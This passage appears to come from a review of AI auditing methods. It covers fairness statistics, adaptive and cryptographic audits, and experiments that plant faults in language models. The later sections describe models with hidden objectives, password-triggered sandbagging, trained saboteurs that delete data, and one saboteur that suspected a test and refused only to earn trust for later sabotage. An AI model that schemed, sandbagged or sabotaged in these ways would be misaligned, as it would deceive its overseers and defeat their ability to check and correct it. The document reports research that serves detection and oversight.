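Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and $\varepsilon$ to 0.02 gives the number of labelled cases needed to get within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. This is $n = \ln 40/(2\times 0.02^2)$, or about 4,600, however many applicants there are in total. Halving the error takes four times as many cases, so an error of 1 point requires about 18,400, while an error of 5 points requires about 740.

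The inequality holds for any true rate, which makes it cautious. The usual approximation uses the measured rates and gives narrower intervals. For the loan model's equal opportunity gap, only the people who would repay count, 420 in group A and 200 in group B:

$$0.10\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times0.1}{420}+\frac{0.8\times0.2}{200}}=0.10\pm0.062$$

The true gap could therefore be from about 4 to 16 points. Narrowing the margin to 2 points either way would take about 2,400 repayers in each group. Only half of group B would repay, so the lender would need about 4,800 applicants from that group alone.

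The same calculation shows which of the lender's verdicts are secure:

| Result | Measured | 95% interval | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, group B | 80% | 76.1% to 83.9% | At least 80% |
| Robust accuracy, group B | 60% | 55.2% to 64.8% | At least 65% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 10 points | 3.8 to 16.2 points | At most 5 points |
| Decisions changed in matched pairs | 31 in 1,000 | 20 to 42 in 1,000 | At most 10 in 1,000 |

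The model clearly fails on the matched pairs and narrowly fails on robust accuracy. A stronger attack could only make the robust accuracy result worse. The other two intervals include the criterion, so the data don't show whether the model meets it.

### Who has to prove what

When the data don't settle whether a model complies, the outcome of the audit depends on who has the burden of proof. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a default claim, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The default can be that the model complies or that it doesn't, much like a legal presumption.

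The loan model would get opposite verdicts under the two presumptions. If the auditor presumes compliance, the auditor has to show that the true equal opportunity gap is above 5 points. With a true gap of exactly 5, samples of this size would produce a measured gap of 10 points or more about 6% of the time. That is slightly above the usual 5% cutoff, so the model passes. If the auditor presumes non-compliance, the lender has to show that the true gap is at most 5 points, which it can't do with a measured gap of 10.

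More data would help the auditor in the first case. If the true gap is 10 points, about 2,500 applications would give the auditor an 80% chance of proving that it is above 5. A company therefore has a reason to hand over as little data as possible if it is presumed compliant, and to hand over more if it is presumed non-compliant.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also criticises New York City's law on hiring software for requiring "statistically significant" audits without specifying the null hypothesis. A statistically significant result can be evidence against a null hypothesis but can't confirm it. If the null hypothesis is that the software is unbiased, an audit of unbiased software can produce a significant result only as a false positive.

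### Many tests at once

A tool that compares ten subgroups on four measures runs 40 tests. Suppose the model has no faults, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is then $1-0.95^{40}$, or 87%, and the average number is two. A developer who investigates every alarm will waste time, and an auditor who publishes the worst one may wrongly report that a sound model is faulty.

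The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error by the number of tests. Each of the 40 tests must then meet a standard of 0.125% instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%. But the correction also makes real faults harder to detect. By this standard, the interval for the loan model's 10-point gap would run from about 0 to 20 points, so the auditor could no longer be sure that there is a gap.

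The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni because it only limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The auditor computes a p-value for each test, which is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the model has no fault. The auditor then sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.125%, and flags that test and all those before it. This method suits a developer who is deciding what to investigate and can tolerate a few false leads, but Bonferroni is safer for a public accusation.

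An auditor can also search for suspicious subgroups in one half of the data and test only the worst one on the other half. This test needs no correction for multiple comparisons, because the auditor did not use the second half to choose the subgroup. However, splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for each step.

All these methods require a complete count of the tests, including those that found nothing and were left out of the report. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* warns that this is difficult when audits are repeated, because nobody knows in advance how many there will be, and each may depend on the results of the previous one. Reusing the same data across audits also invalidates the basic guarantees.

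### Choosing cases as results come in

Experienced testers rarely work through a fixed random sample. They try a few cases, notice a weakness, and look for more cases like it. This saves effort when an expert has to grade every answer, but it violates the assumptions of standard statistical tests. Someone who recalculates an ordinary p-value after every case and stops as soon as it looks significant will eventually raise a false alarm about any model.

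Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, developed a test that allows this way of working. It weighs two null hypotheses against each other:

- The model's null is that the model has no failure mode. Every subgroup that makes up at least a certain share of cases, such as 5%, meets the required success rate.
- The auditor's null is that the auditor's search will succeed. By case number $m$ at the latest, the auditor will have settled on subgroups where the model falls short.

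Evidence against the model's null works like a gambler's wealth. The auditor starts with 1 unit, picks a subgroup, draws a random case from it, and bets that the model will get it wrong. In the simplest version, the wealth after $t$ cases is:

$$E_t=\prod_{k=1}^{t}\frac{p(Y_k;\,q-\delta)}{p(Y_k;\,q)}$$

$Y_k$ is the result of case $k$, right or wrong. The denominator of each fraction is the probability of that result if the model's success rate is exactly the required rate, $q$. The numerator is the probability of the same result at a lower rate, $q-\delta$, which the auditor chose in advance.

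Suppose the required rate is 80% and the auditor bets that the model's actual rate is 50%. Each wrong decision by the model multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and each right one multiplies it by 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. If the model is right exactly 80% of the time, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the model is right more often, the auditor loses money on average.

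A gambler who makes only fair or losing bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20. The auditor can therefore stop and report a failure mode as soon as the wealth reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. In general, the threshold is $1/\alpha$ for a permitted risk of $\alpha$. For example:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
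| Decision | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Wealth | 2.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 9.8 | 6.1 | 15.3 | 9.5 | 23.8 |

Five failures in eight cases are enough. The guarantee holds even if the auditor switched subgroups after every case or had no plan for when to stop. A test planned for exactly eight cases from one subgroup would give stronger evidence from the same result, with a p-value of about 1%, because it would not have to allow for that flexibility.

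The auditor has to choose each bet before seeing the result and draw each case at random from the chosen subgroup. If the auditor writes the cases by hand or generates them with a language model, a run of failures still reveals a weakness, but Zhou and colleagues note that this weakness may affect a smaller share of real cases than the test was meant to cover.

The same bet works for robust accuracy if a case counts as a success only when the model withstands the attack. Small shortfalls still take many cases to detect. Group B's robust accuracy is 60%, and the criterion is 65%. Even an auditor who bet on exactly 60% would typically need about 560 cases to reach a wealth of 20, but the lender has only 400 applicants from that group.

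Betting on the wrong rate can also lose money when the model is failing. If a subgroup's true success rate is 70%, the bet on 50% tends to lose, even though the model falls short of the 80% requirement. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested a version that estimates the failure rate from earlier results and adjusts the next bet. Another version divides the initial stake among many possible starting points, so that losses while the auditor is still searching matter less, and a third combines the two methods.

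#### Passing the audit

A pass takes longer. Zhou and colleagues proved that no valid test of the auditor's null can do better than guessing before case $m$, because until then the auditor might still find a failure mode. From case $m$ onwards, the auditor places a second series of bets that the model will do well even on the subgroups where it looks weakest. With a required rate of 80% and a bet on 90%, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.125 and each failure halves it. The wealth needs at least 26 successes in a row to reach 20, so with $m = 40$ the earliest possible pass is at case 65.

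The two series need no Bonferroni correction. If the model has no failure mode, the auditor can't find one, so at most one of the two null hypotheses is true, and at most one can be falsely rejected.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 448 difficult science questions from the GPQA benchmark. They simulated a model's results and set the required rate at 85%. In some runs, they planted a weakness in chemistry. An automated auditor learned from each graded answer which questions the model would probably get wrong. It found the weakness far more often than auditors with fixed plans, and the combined betting method worked best. An auditor that already knew where the weakness was could prove it in 15 to 25 cases. When there was no weakness, the model usually passed and no method reported a false failure.

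They also audited a real language-model system that extracts information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across the 28 categories, and 11 fell below the required 83%. The automated auditor wasn't given these rates, but it soon concentrated on the weaker categories. The combined method again needed fewer cases than any other except an auditor that was given the weak categories in advance.

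In the GPQA experiment, the auditors with fixed plans often passed flawed models. Their passes were statistically valid because the null hypothesis was only that this particular search would succeed, and it did not. A pass is evidence about the model as a whole only if the auditor would eventually find any existing failure mode, and even then the proof requires an ever larger budget. A report of a passed audit should therefore describe how the auditor searched. The experiments used automated auditors, so they don't show how well people would search.

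A test that remains valid at any stopping point also suits monitoring after release. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, argue that auditors should continuously check whether a deployed system still meets its requirements, because its users and data change. They point out that correct answers may arrive late or never. A lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was repaid.

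### Getting more from each query

An auditor who knows something about a model's structure may need far fewer queries. Suppose the auditor knows that a model approves everyone above some income, but doesn't know the cut-off. With 1,000 applicants who all have different incomes, ten queries are enough to find it, because each one halves the remaining range. The auditor then knows the model's decision on all 1,000 people and can calculate the gap in approval rates exactly.

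*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) generalises this idea. The auditor knows what type of model the company uses and what its applicants are like. It tracks the version space, the set of all models of that type that agree with every answer so far. Each query rules out some models, and the auditor stops when all those remaining have nearly the same approval gap, without needing to find out which one the company uses.

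This also guards against a company that changes its model after the audit. If the new model is of the same type and agrees with the earlier answers, it is still in the version space, so its approval gap must be close to the auditor's estimate. Random sampling does not give this protection. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, the auditor has queried the model on half of the people in a group, and the company can move the approval gap by up to 50 percentage points by changing its decisions on the other half.

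Finding the best possible sequence of queries takes too much computation, so Yan and Zhang also give a practical method that needs somewhat more queries. How many queries an auditor can save depends on the model. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs, with normally distributed data, the number of queries grows roughly with the smaller of $d$ and $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of input fields and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. With 20 fields and a permitted error of 2 percentage points, $d$ is 20 and $1/\varepsilon^2$ is 2,500, so choosing queries well greatly reduces the number needed. For much more flexible models, Yan and Zhang proved that in some cases no method does much better than random sampling. Large neural networks are very flexible, so auditors shouldn't count on saving many queries when testing them.

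Explanations can reduce the number of queries further. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how an auditor can test whether a particular field, such as a postcode, affects a model's decisions. Without explanations, the auditor can try random pairs of applications that differ only in that field. If 1% of pairs get different decisions, about 300 pairs give a 95% chance of finding at least one. With a linear model, a single query is enough if the company returns a counterfactual, meaning the smallest change to the application that would reverse the decision. That change involves every field with nonzero weight, so if it doesn't change the postcode, the postcode has no effect. Other kinds of explanation helped less in the worst case, and the main results assume that the company tells the truth.

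#### Three properties from one set of queries

Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2025), in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, estimate robustness, individual fairness and group fairness together. Suppose a lender runs three checks on each applicant, records each as +1 (passed) or −1 (failed), and approves anyone who passes at least two. With +1 for approval and −1 for refusal, this rule is the same as:

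$$h(x)=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2+\tfrac12x_3-\tfrac12x_1x_2x_3$$

Every yes-or-no rule for such fields has a formula of this kind. The weights are the rule's Fourier coefficients, one for each combination of fields, and their squares add up to 1.

Robustness follows directly from the coefficients. Suppose each field independently flips with probability $(1-\rho)/2$. Compare the decisions before and after, counting +1 if they are the same and −1 if they differ. If the fields are independent and evenly balanced, the average is:

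$$\sum_{S}\rho^{|S|}\,\hat h(S)^2$$

$\hat h(S)$ is the coefficient of the combination $S$, and $|S|$ is the number of fields in it. If each field has a 5% chance of flipping, $\rho$ is 0.9 and the average is 3 × ¼ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.9³ = 0.857, so the decision changes in about 7% of cases.

For individual fairness, Ajarra and colleagues use a similar sum but allow only a limited number of fields to flip. For group fairness, they use the coefficients that involve the protected attribute. If $x_1$ in the example recorded an applicant's group, 75% of one group and 25% of the other would get a loan, and its coefficient of ½ would equal the gap between these approval rates.

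With 20 fields there are more than a million coefficients, so the method looks only for the large ones. It splits the coefficients into two sets according to whether they include the first field, and uses queries to estimate the sum of the squares in each set. It drops any set with a small sum and splits each remaining set by the next field. Because the squares of all the coefficients add up to 1, only a few sets can remain after each round.

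In theory, the number of queries needed grows with $1/\varepsilon$ for robustness and individual fairness, and with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for group fairness. Ajarra and colleagues tested their method on three types of model and three datasets, and it estimated the approval gap more accurately than random sampling in all nine combinations. The average error fell from 7.7 points to 0.6 for one model of the COMPAS data, but only from 25.4 to 22.0 for a model of drug use, which is too large to be useful.

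Some of the comparisons look too favourable to the method. In one robustness test with 1,000 samples, its error was 7.8 points, while random sampling's was 33.3. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate from a random sample of that size should be within about 4 points of the truth 95% of the time. Sampling error alone can't explain the difference, and the baseline may have drawn its cases from a different population. The method measures robustness to random flips, not to the worst change an attacker could choose, so it can't replace an adversarial module.

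### When the auditee's answers can't be trusted

All these methods assume that the auditor sees the decisions that ordinary users get. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut emissions only during them, a case Vadlamani and colleagues mention as a warning about AI benchmarks. A company that can tell which queries come from an auditor could likewise answer them all with a fairer model than the one it uses for everyone else, and sending more queries would not help.

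*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an auditor could detect this from what it already knows about the task. Suppose the auditor has past loan applications and knows who repaid. An honest company's model should get most of them right. A dishonest company has to change some of its model's answers to look fair, and those changes usually cause extra mistakes.

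The loan model approves 72% of group A and 50% of group B. To show the auditor equal approval rates without changing any decisions for group A, the company would have to approve 88 people in group B whom the model refused. If 30 of those people would repay and 58 would default, accuracy falls from 82.4% to 79.6%. An auditor who expects at least 80% accuracy would become suspicious, but one who accepts 78% would not.

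The auditor has to keep this knowledge secret, so a public test set offers no protection. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues proved that if a company knows what the auditor considers plausible, it can always find answers that look both fair and plausible, as long as such answers exist.

Even when the auditor's data are secret, the chance of detecting false answers depends on how much the correct answers in those data differ between groups and how many errors the auditor tolerates. If the correct answers show no gap between the groups, a company that falsifies its answers to remove a gap brings them closer to the correct ones, and the chance of detection is zero. The auditor has to tolerate some errors because honest models also make mistakes, so a dishonest company can escape detection by keeping its errors within that limit.

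In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, companies could hide gaps in approval rates of 10 to 20 percentage points. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then raised the number of queries from 100 to 5,000 for two photograph tasks and for two types of model that predicted employment. The unfairness that a company could hide fell to zero in only one of these four cases, recognising whether someone in a photograph was smiling. Honest models do this very well, so the auditor could insist on high accuracy. Loan repayment is much harder to predict, so a lender would probably have more room to hide unfairness.

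These experiments assume the worst case for the auditor, in which the company recognises every audit query and sees them all before answering. An auditor who sends queries one at a time through ordinary accounts would be harder to deceive. Approval rates are also the easiest fairness measure to manipulate, because they don't depend on whether the decisions are correct.

### Cryptographic audits

Cryptography can prove that the company used the same model for the audit and for its customers, without revealing the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. To make a commitment, the company publishes a short code calculated from its model. The code reveals nothing about the model, and the company can't match it to a different model later. A zero-knowledge proof then shows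 that a calculation used the committed model correctly, without revealing anything else.

A sound audit with these tools has four steps:

1. The company commits to its model.
2. The auditor sends test cases that the company has not seen before.
3. The company returns the results, with a proof that they came from the committed model.
4. After release, every customer receives a similar proof with each decision.

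Luck and colleagues show that a certificate based on data the company already knew may not hold for new cases, so the auditor's data must be independent of the model.

The proofs can also cover training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the company commits to both its training data and its model and proves that it trained the model on that data. Auditors can later ask questions about either. In *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), the paper that introduced ZkAudit, the proofs for one small image model cost $2,417. Sharing the calculation among several computers instead would have cost $475,234 in data transfer alone, with weaker security. According to the paper, a complete audit must also verify that the input data are genuine and that the company prepared them correctly.

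*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) considers organisations, such as banks, that train a model together without showing each other their data. A bank could mislead even a trusted auditor by supplying different data for the audit from what it used in training. The paper's system, Arc, gives each customer a cryptographic receipt that links a decision to the original model and training data, and the customer can use it to request an audit of that decision long afterwards. Arc is up to 10,000 times faster than earlier methods at checking that the data match.

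Proofs of simple fairness measures already take little computing time. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proved a gap in approval rates for 32,768 real American mortgage applications, in 32 batches that took less than 4 seconds each. The result was within 0.3 percentage points of the true value. The design's proofs of robustness and calibration are still only proposals. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies the approach to a bank that must prove its credit scores come from the model it declared. The auditor receives the proof and the commitment to the model, but not the model itself.

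According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), zero-knowledge proofs still take too much computation for large language models with tens of billions of parameters. Running the model inside a secure part of a processor, which signs a statement of which model and test it ran, takes less computation. The auditor then has to trust the hardware and its manufacturer instead of a mathematical proof.

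## Controlled experiments: whether the tests find real faults

Researchers can grade a test only when they know what it should have found. A successful adversarial attack is easy to check, because anyone can feed the altered input to the model and see the mistake, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that the model has no such fault. Searches for unequal treatment have the same limitation. When researchers plant the faults themselves, they can count how many an auditor finds and misses. So far they have done this mostly with language models.

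### Stronger attacks on published defences

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, retested nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them relied on making gradients useless to an attacker, such as by adding randomness or a processing step that has no gradient. The researchers averaged over the randomness, replaced the steps that had no gradient with smooth approximations, and attacked again. Robust accuracy fell below 10% for six of the defences, and a seventh partly failed.

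That work needed experts to redesign the attack for each defence. Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks, as a standard test that needed no redesign. They ran it on more than 50 published models. All but one had lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. A drop of 10 points would take the loan model's robust accuracy from 68.4% to 58.4%, below the lender's overall criterion of 65%.

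The same thing has happened with defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material the model reads). They adapted their attacks to each defence, using gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. A tool that replays a fixed list of attack prompts, as COMPL-AI does, could easily underestimate attack success in the same way.

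All these researchers chose models advertised as robust. A weak attack module does little harm when testing an ordinary image model, which usually fails even simple attacks. The risk of a misleading result is greatest with models that score well, because the score may reflect a hard-to-attack design or just a poor attack.

### Counting cases of unequal treatment

*Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (Monjezi, Tan and colleagues, 2023) compared four programs that search for cases in which changing only a protected attribute changes the model's result. Each program ran for 15 minutes on a neural network that predicts income from census data, with sex as the protected attribute. The researchers' own tool, DICE, generated about 79,000 such cases. Among the earlier tools, AEQUITAS generated 10,400, ADF 18,200 and NeuronFair 21,600.

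These figures compare one search with another and do not show how much any search gains over random sampling. They also do not show how common discrimination is, because measuring that requires a random sample like the ones Themis uses. DICE generates as many cases as it can around each promising one, so many of the 79,000 may be near-duplicates.

It is also unclear how many of DICE's 79,000 cases could be real people. A later experiment by Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, gives a rough idea of how hard it is to generate realistic cases. They generated artificial census records and checked whether each lay about as close to a cluster of real records as real people's records do. When they fitted the generator to the data, 40% to 53% of the records passed on average, depending on the fitting method. When they set the strength of the relationships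 between fields arbitrarily, at most 2% passed. These records did not come from a fairness search, so the share of realistic cases in DICE's results could be higher or lower.

DICE's more useful contribution may be that it ranks cases by severity. Suppose the tool tries all 16 combinations of sex, race and age group on one person. If the output never changes, the model has used 0 bits of protected information. If the output depends only on which of four equally common age groups the person is in, the model has used 2 bits, and if all 16 combinations give different outputs, it has used 4. An hour's run on the census model produced 230,593 test cases, of which only six reached the maximum of 5.3 bits, few enough for a developer to look at by hand. DICE also identified single neurons that contributed to the problem, and switching them on or off cut the measured discrimination by 20% with a 3%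 loss of accuracy.

### Whether a fairness repair survives a change in the data

A repair that works on one dataset may fail on next year's. The 2026 study tests this with a search much like an adversarial attack, except that it alters the whole dataset instead of one person's record:

1. A program infers from the data which fields influence which others. It usually can't settle every direction. In the census data, gender might influence occupation, or occupation might influence how people record gender, and both fit the figures.
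2. For each way of settling the directions, the program creates 1,000 versions with slightly different strengths of influence. It generates a new dataset from a version and rejects records that look unlike real ones.
3. It trains models on these neighbouring datasets and measures how much the repair changes the equal opportunity gap.
4. It keeps searching around the pair of datasets with the largest difference, and stops when the repair works on one and fails on the other, or after four hours.

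Monjezi and colleagues tried this on six public datasets, including the census data and COMPAS. They report results for repairs that adjust a finished model's decisions on 15 combinations of dataset and model type. Threshold Optimizer, which sets a separate cut-off for each group as Hardt and colleagues proposed, gave consistent results in 5 of the 15. Calibrated Equalized Odds, which is designed to even out errors while keeping scores calibrated, did so in 2. With a simple model of the census data, Threshold Optimizer narrowed the gap by 10 percentage points on one neighbouring dataset and widened it by 27 on another.

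Threshold Optimizer gave consistent results for all three model types on a dataset of school students. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the repair never changed the gap by more than 3 points in either direction, which left little room for the results to differ.

Leaving out input fields, another common repair, also had unpredictable effects. One standard method for choosing which fields to keep changed the gap in the original census data by only 2 points. On neighbouring datasets, the change ranged from a 29-point increase to a 44-point decrease. The 44-point decrease came with a 50-point fall in the F1 score, so the gap shrank largely because the model no longer made useful predictions.

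The search looks for the worst neighbour it can find, so 5 in 15 is not the chance that a repair will last in practice. The method also assumes that no hidden factor influences the recorded fields and that their relationships are roughly linear. As a simpler additional check, a lender could apply the repair to data from several years and see whether the gap shrinks in all of them.

### Teams that audit a model with a planted fault

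In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Further training taught the model not to reveal this, and four teams were then asked to find out what was wrong with it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. One team without access is too few to prove that access made the difference, but the result is consistent with the case for white-box and outside-the-box audits.

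*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) mixed faulty models with sound ones, which made the task harder than auditing a model already known to have a problem. A red team at the UK AI Security Institute trained five models. Two sandbagged, or hid an ability during testing, by doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were sound but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or using double negatives. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models, using prompts, the models' answers and white-box probes (small classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity).

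The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three sound models as sandbaggers. The probes responded to one of the sandbaggers, but they also responded to the double negatives. In a second phase, with 80 more hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of every sandbagger. It sometimes improved the sound models too, so it is better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

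A third experiment had a better result, but the fault was easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but did not train them to hide it. They also included two harmless versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model, and a researcher then had two hours to review the results. The researcher correctly identified which of the five models were saboteurs.

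The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always described the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the agent averaged over thousands of conversations, many of which contained unrelated bad behaviour. The researcher found the evidence by reading the conversations with the worst scores. An audit tool that reports only averages would have the same problem.

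Three out of three is also a small sample. An audit that caught only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch three in a row about 5% of the time.

### AI agents that audit on their own

Human teams are expensive, and once a team has played a game, it knows the answer. An AI agent can play the same game hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can estimate a detection rate and compare tools.

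In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* presented three such agents. The first investigated the same hidden-objective model as the human teams and found the objective in 13% of attempts, tending to fix on an early idea. When many copies worked in parallel and another agent combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data were essential to this success. The second agent wrote tests for a named behaviour, and its test could tell a model with the behaviour from one without it in 88% of runs. The third held hundreds of conversations and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but people had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Anthropic warns that it also used the hidden-objective model while developing the first agent, which may have inflated that agent's results.

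Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, gave agents a much larger set of targets. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, each in four differently trained models, for a total of 56. The training also taught the models not to admit the behaviour when asked. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten was right, and it repeated every audit 16 times. The researchers gave it different extra tools in turn:

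| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, another auditing agent | Black-box | 30.9% |
| A helper model that writes many openings for the target's answers | Black-box | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's messages | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A helper model that gives the target plain text to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
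| Pushing the target's internal activity towards "honesty" | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box, meaning they don't use the model's internals. But the auditor has to control how the model's input begins and which part of the conversation the model writes, which a chat window doesn't allow. An outside auditor with only a customer's account might not be able to use them.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with the stronger training against admitting faults. One reason is that when a tool pushed a model towards "honesty", the model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent spent its time on those. In other cases the agent misread real evidence. For example, Petri's summaries described one model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation, and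 the agent mistook this for flattery.

These results therefore measure the agent as well as the tools. A more capable agent might do better with the same white-box evidence, so *AuditBench* doesn't show that an auditor gains nothing from seeing inside a model.

In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted the faults closest to those a fairness module tests for. They trained models to answer medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or giving Asian patients low doses. An agent audited 163 of these models, starting from ten answers that showed the bias. It described the race bias best and the age bias worst. All three white-box tools improved the results for race, but one worsened them for age. Black-box audits worked best on models whose written reasoning openly mentioned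 the patient's group (a correlation of 0.79). A matched-pair test doesn't depend on the model's written reasoning, so it would be a sensible addition to such an audit.

### False alarms

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted fault, so the agent's 58% success rate doesn't show how often it would accuse a sound model. The two games that included sound models gave opposite results. The auditors accused all three sound models in the sandbagging game and neither of the two in the sabotage game.

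Some false alarms may describe real behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their base model had quirks before they planted any. If an auditor accurately reports one of these original quirks, the scoring still counts it as a mistake.

The false alarm rate matters most when faults are rare. Suppose an auditor flags 60% of faulty models and 50% of sound ones. Among 100 models, 10 of them faulty, it would raise 6 correct alarms and 45 false ones. Its reports would still be useful as leads, but a person would need to check them before concluding that a model is faulty.

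Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, tried to get clearer evidence by training a fresh copy of the base model to imitate the suspect model's answers to ordinary questions. The copy picked up the planted behaviour but less of the training to hide it. When asked directly about hidden goals, the suspect models described their behaviour in about 22% of answers on average, and the copies did so in 65% at their peak during training. The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 three randomly chosen answers and asked it to describe the hidden behaviour or conclude that there was none. It identified at least the general topic in 78% of draws for the copies and 38% for the suspect models.

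The researchers also copied a model with no planted quirk. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at most 1.5% of the copy's answers contained a claim to have the behaviour. For the other two, self-promotion and seeking an emotional bond with users, the figure reached 16.5%, mostly because the wording of the question pushed the model to name a goal. The method requires the probabilities behind the suspect's answers, and it worked much less well when the copy started from a different, smaller model.

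### Whether the models recognised the test

A model that can tell an audit from ordinary use could behave well only during the audit, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did in emissions tests. One of the saboteurs in the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues showed signs of this. A fictional employee told it to release another model without permission. In its private reasoning, it referred to a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, considered that it might be in a test, and noted that refusing could earn it trust for later sabotage. It then looked up the rule the employee had cited, found that it didn't exist, and refused. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

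This is one transcript, and the model could have refused a suspicious request without recognising the test. The transcript still shows why access to a model's reasoning can matter. The other experiments provide little evidence on whether models recognise tests. The red team trained the sandbagging models to perform badly unless they saw a password, so these models simulated test recognition without having to recognise a test. *AuditBench* trained its models to deny their faults, which is also different from noticing an audit. According to Prasanna and colleagues, no test model yet built evades audits strategically and reliably.

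Auditors have tried to make their tests harder to recognise. In January 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced a version of Petri with more realistic scenarios. In March it introduced a measure of how easily the agent's transcripts can be told apart from real use, and reported a test of whether giving the agent resources from real deployments helped. More realistic tests reduce the risk that a model will recognise them but can't rule it out, especially if the model responds to details that people overlook.

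### How the planting affects the result

The way researchers plant a fault can affect whether an audit finds it as much as the fault itself does. *AuditBench* trained some models on documents that described their behaviour and others on example conversations. Averaged over all the tools, the auditing agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both had the same 14 behaviours. For the models trained on documents, the best tool had them continue plain text, and it reached 86.6% on one type. It probably worked well because the models reproduced content from those documents, which would not exist for a fault that arose by accident.

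Planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models into which other researchers had planted harmless quirks. A tool that translates a model's internal activity into words revealed the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Tests on damaged models could make such a tool look worse than it is. But among the medical models with a gender bias, a similar tool revealed less of the bias in those that had stayed better at ordinary conversation. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing a test model's knowledge, conversation and reasoning with the original's before using it. They repaired much of the damage by blending the trained model's parameters with the original ones.

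Some planted faults may barely show in a model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models against criteria set in advance. To qualify, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary Qwen3-14B model did. Only 7 of the 13 qualified. When an auditor fails to find a behaviour that a model rarely shows, the cause may be how the behaviour was planted rather than the audit.

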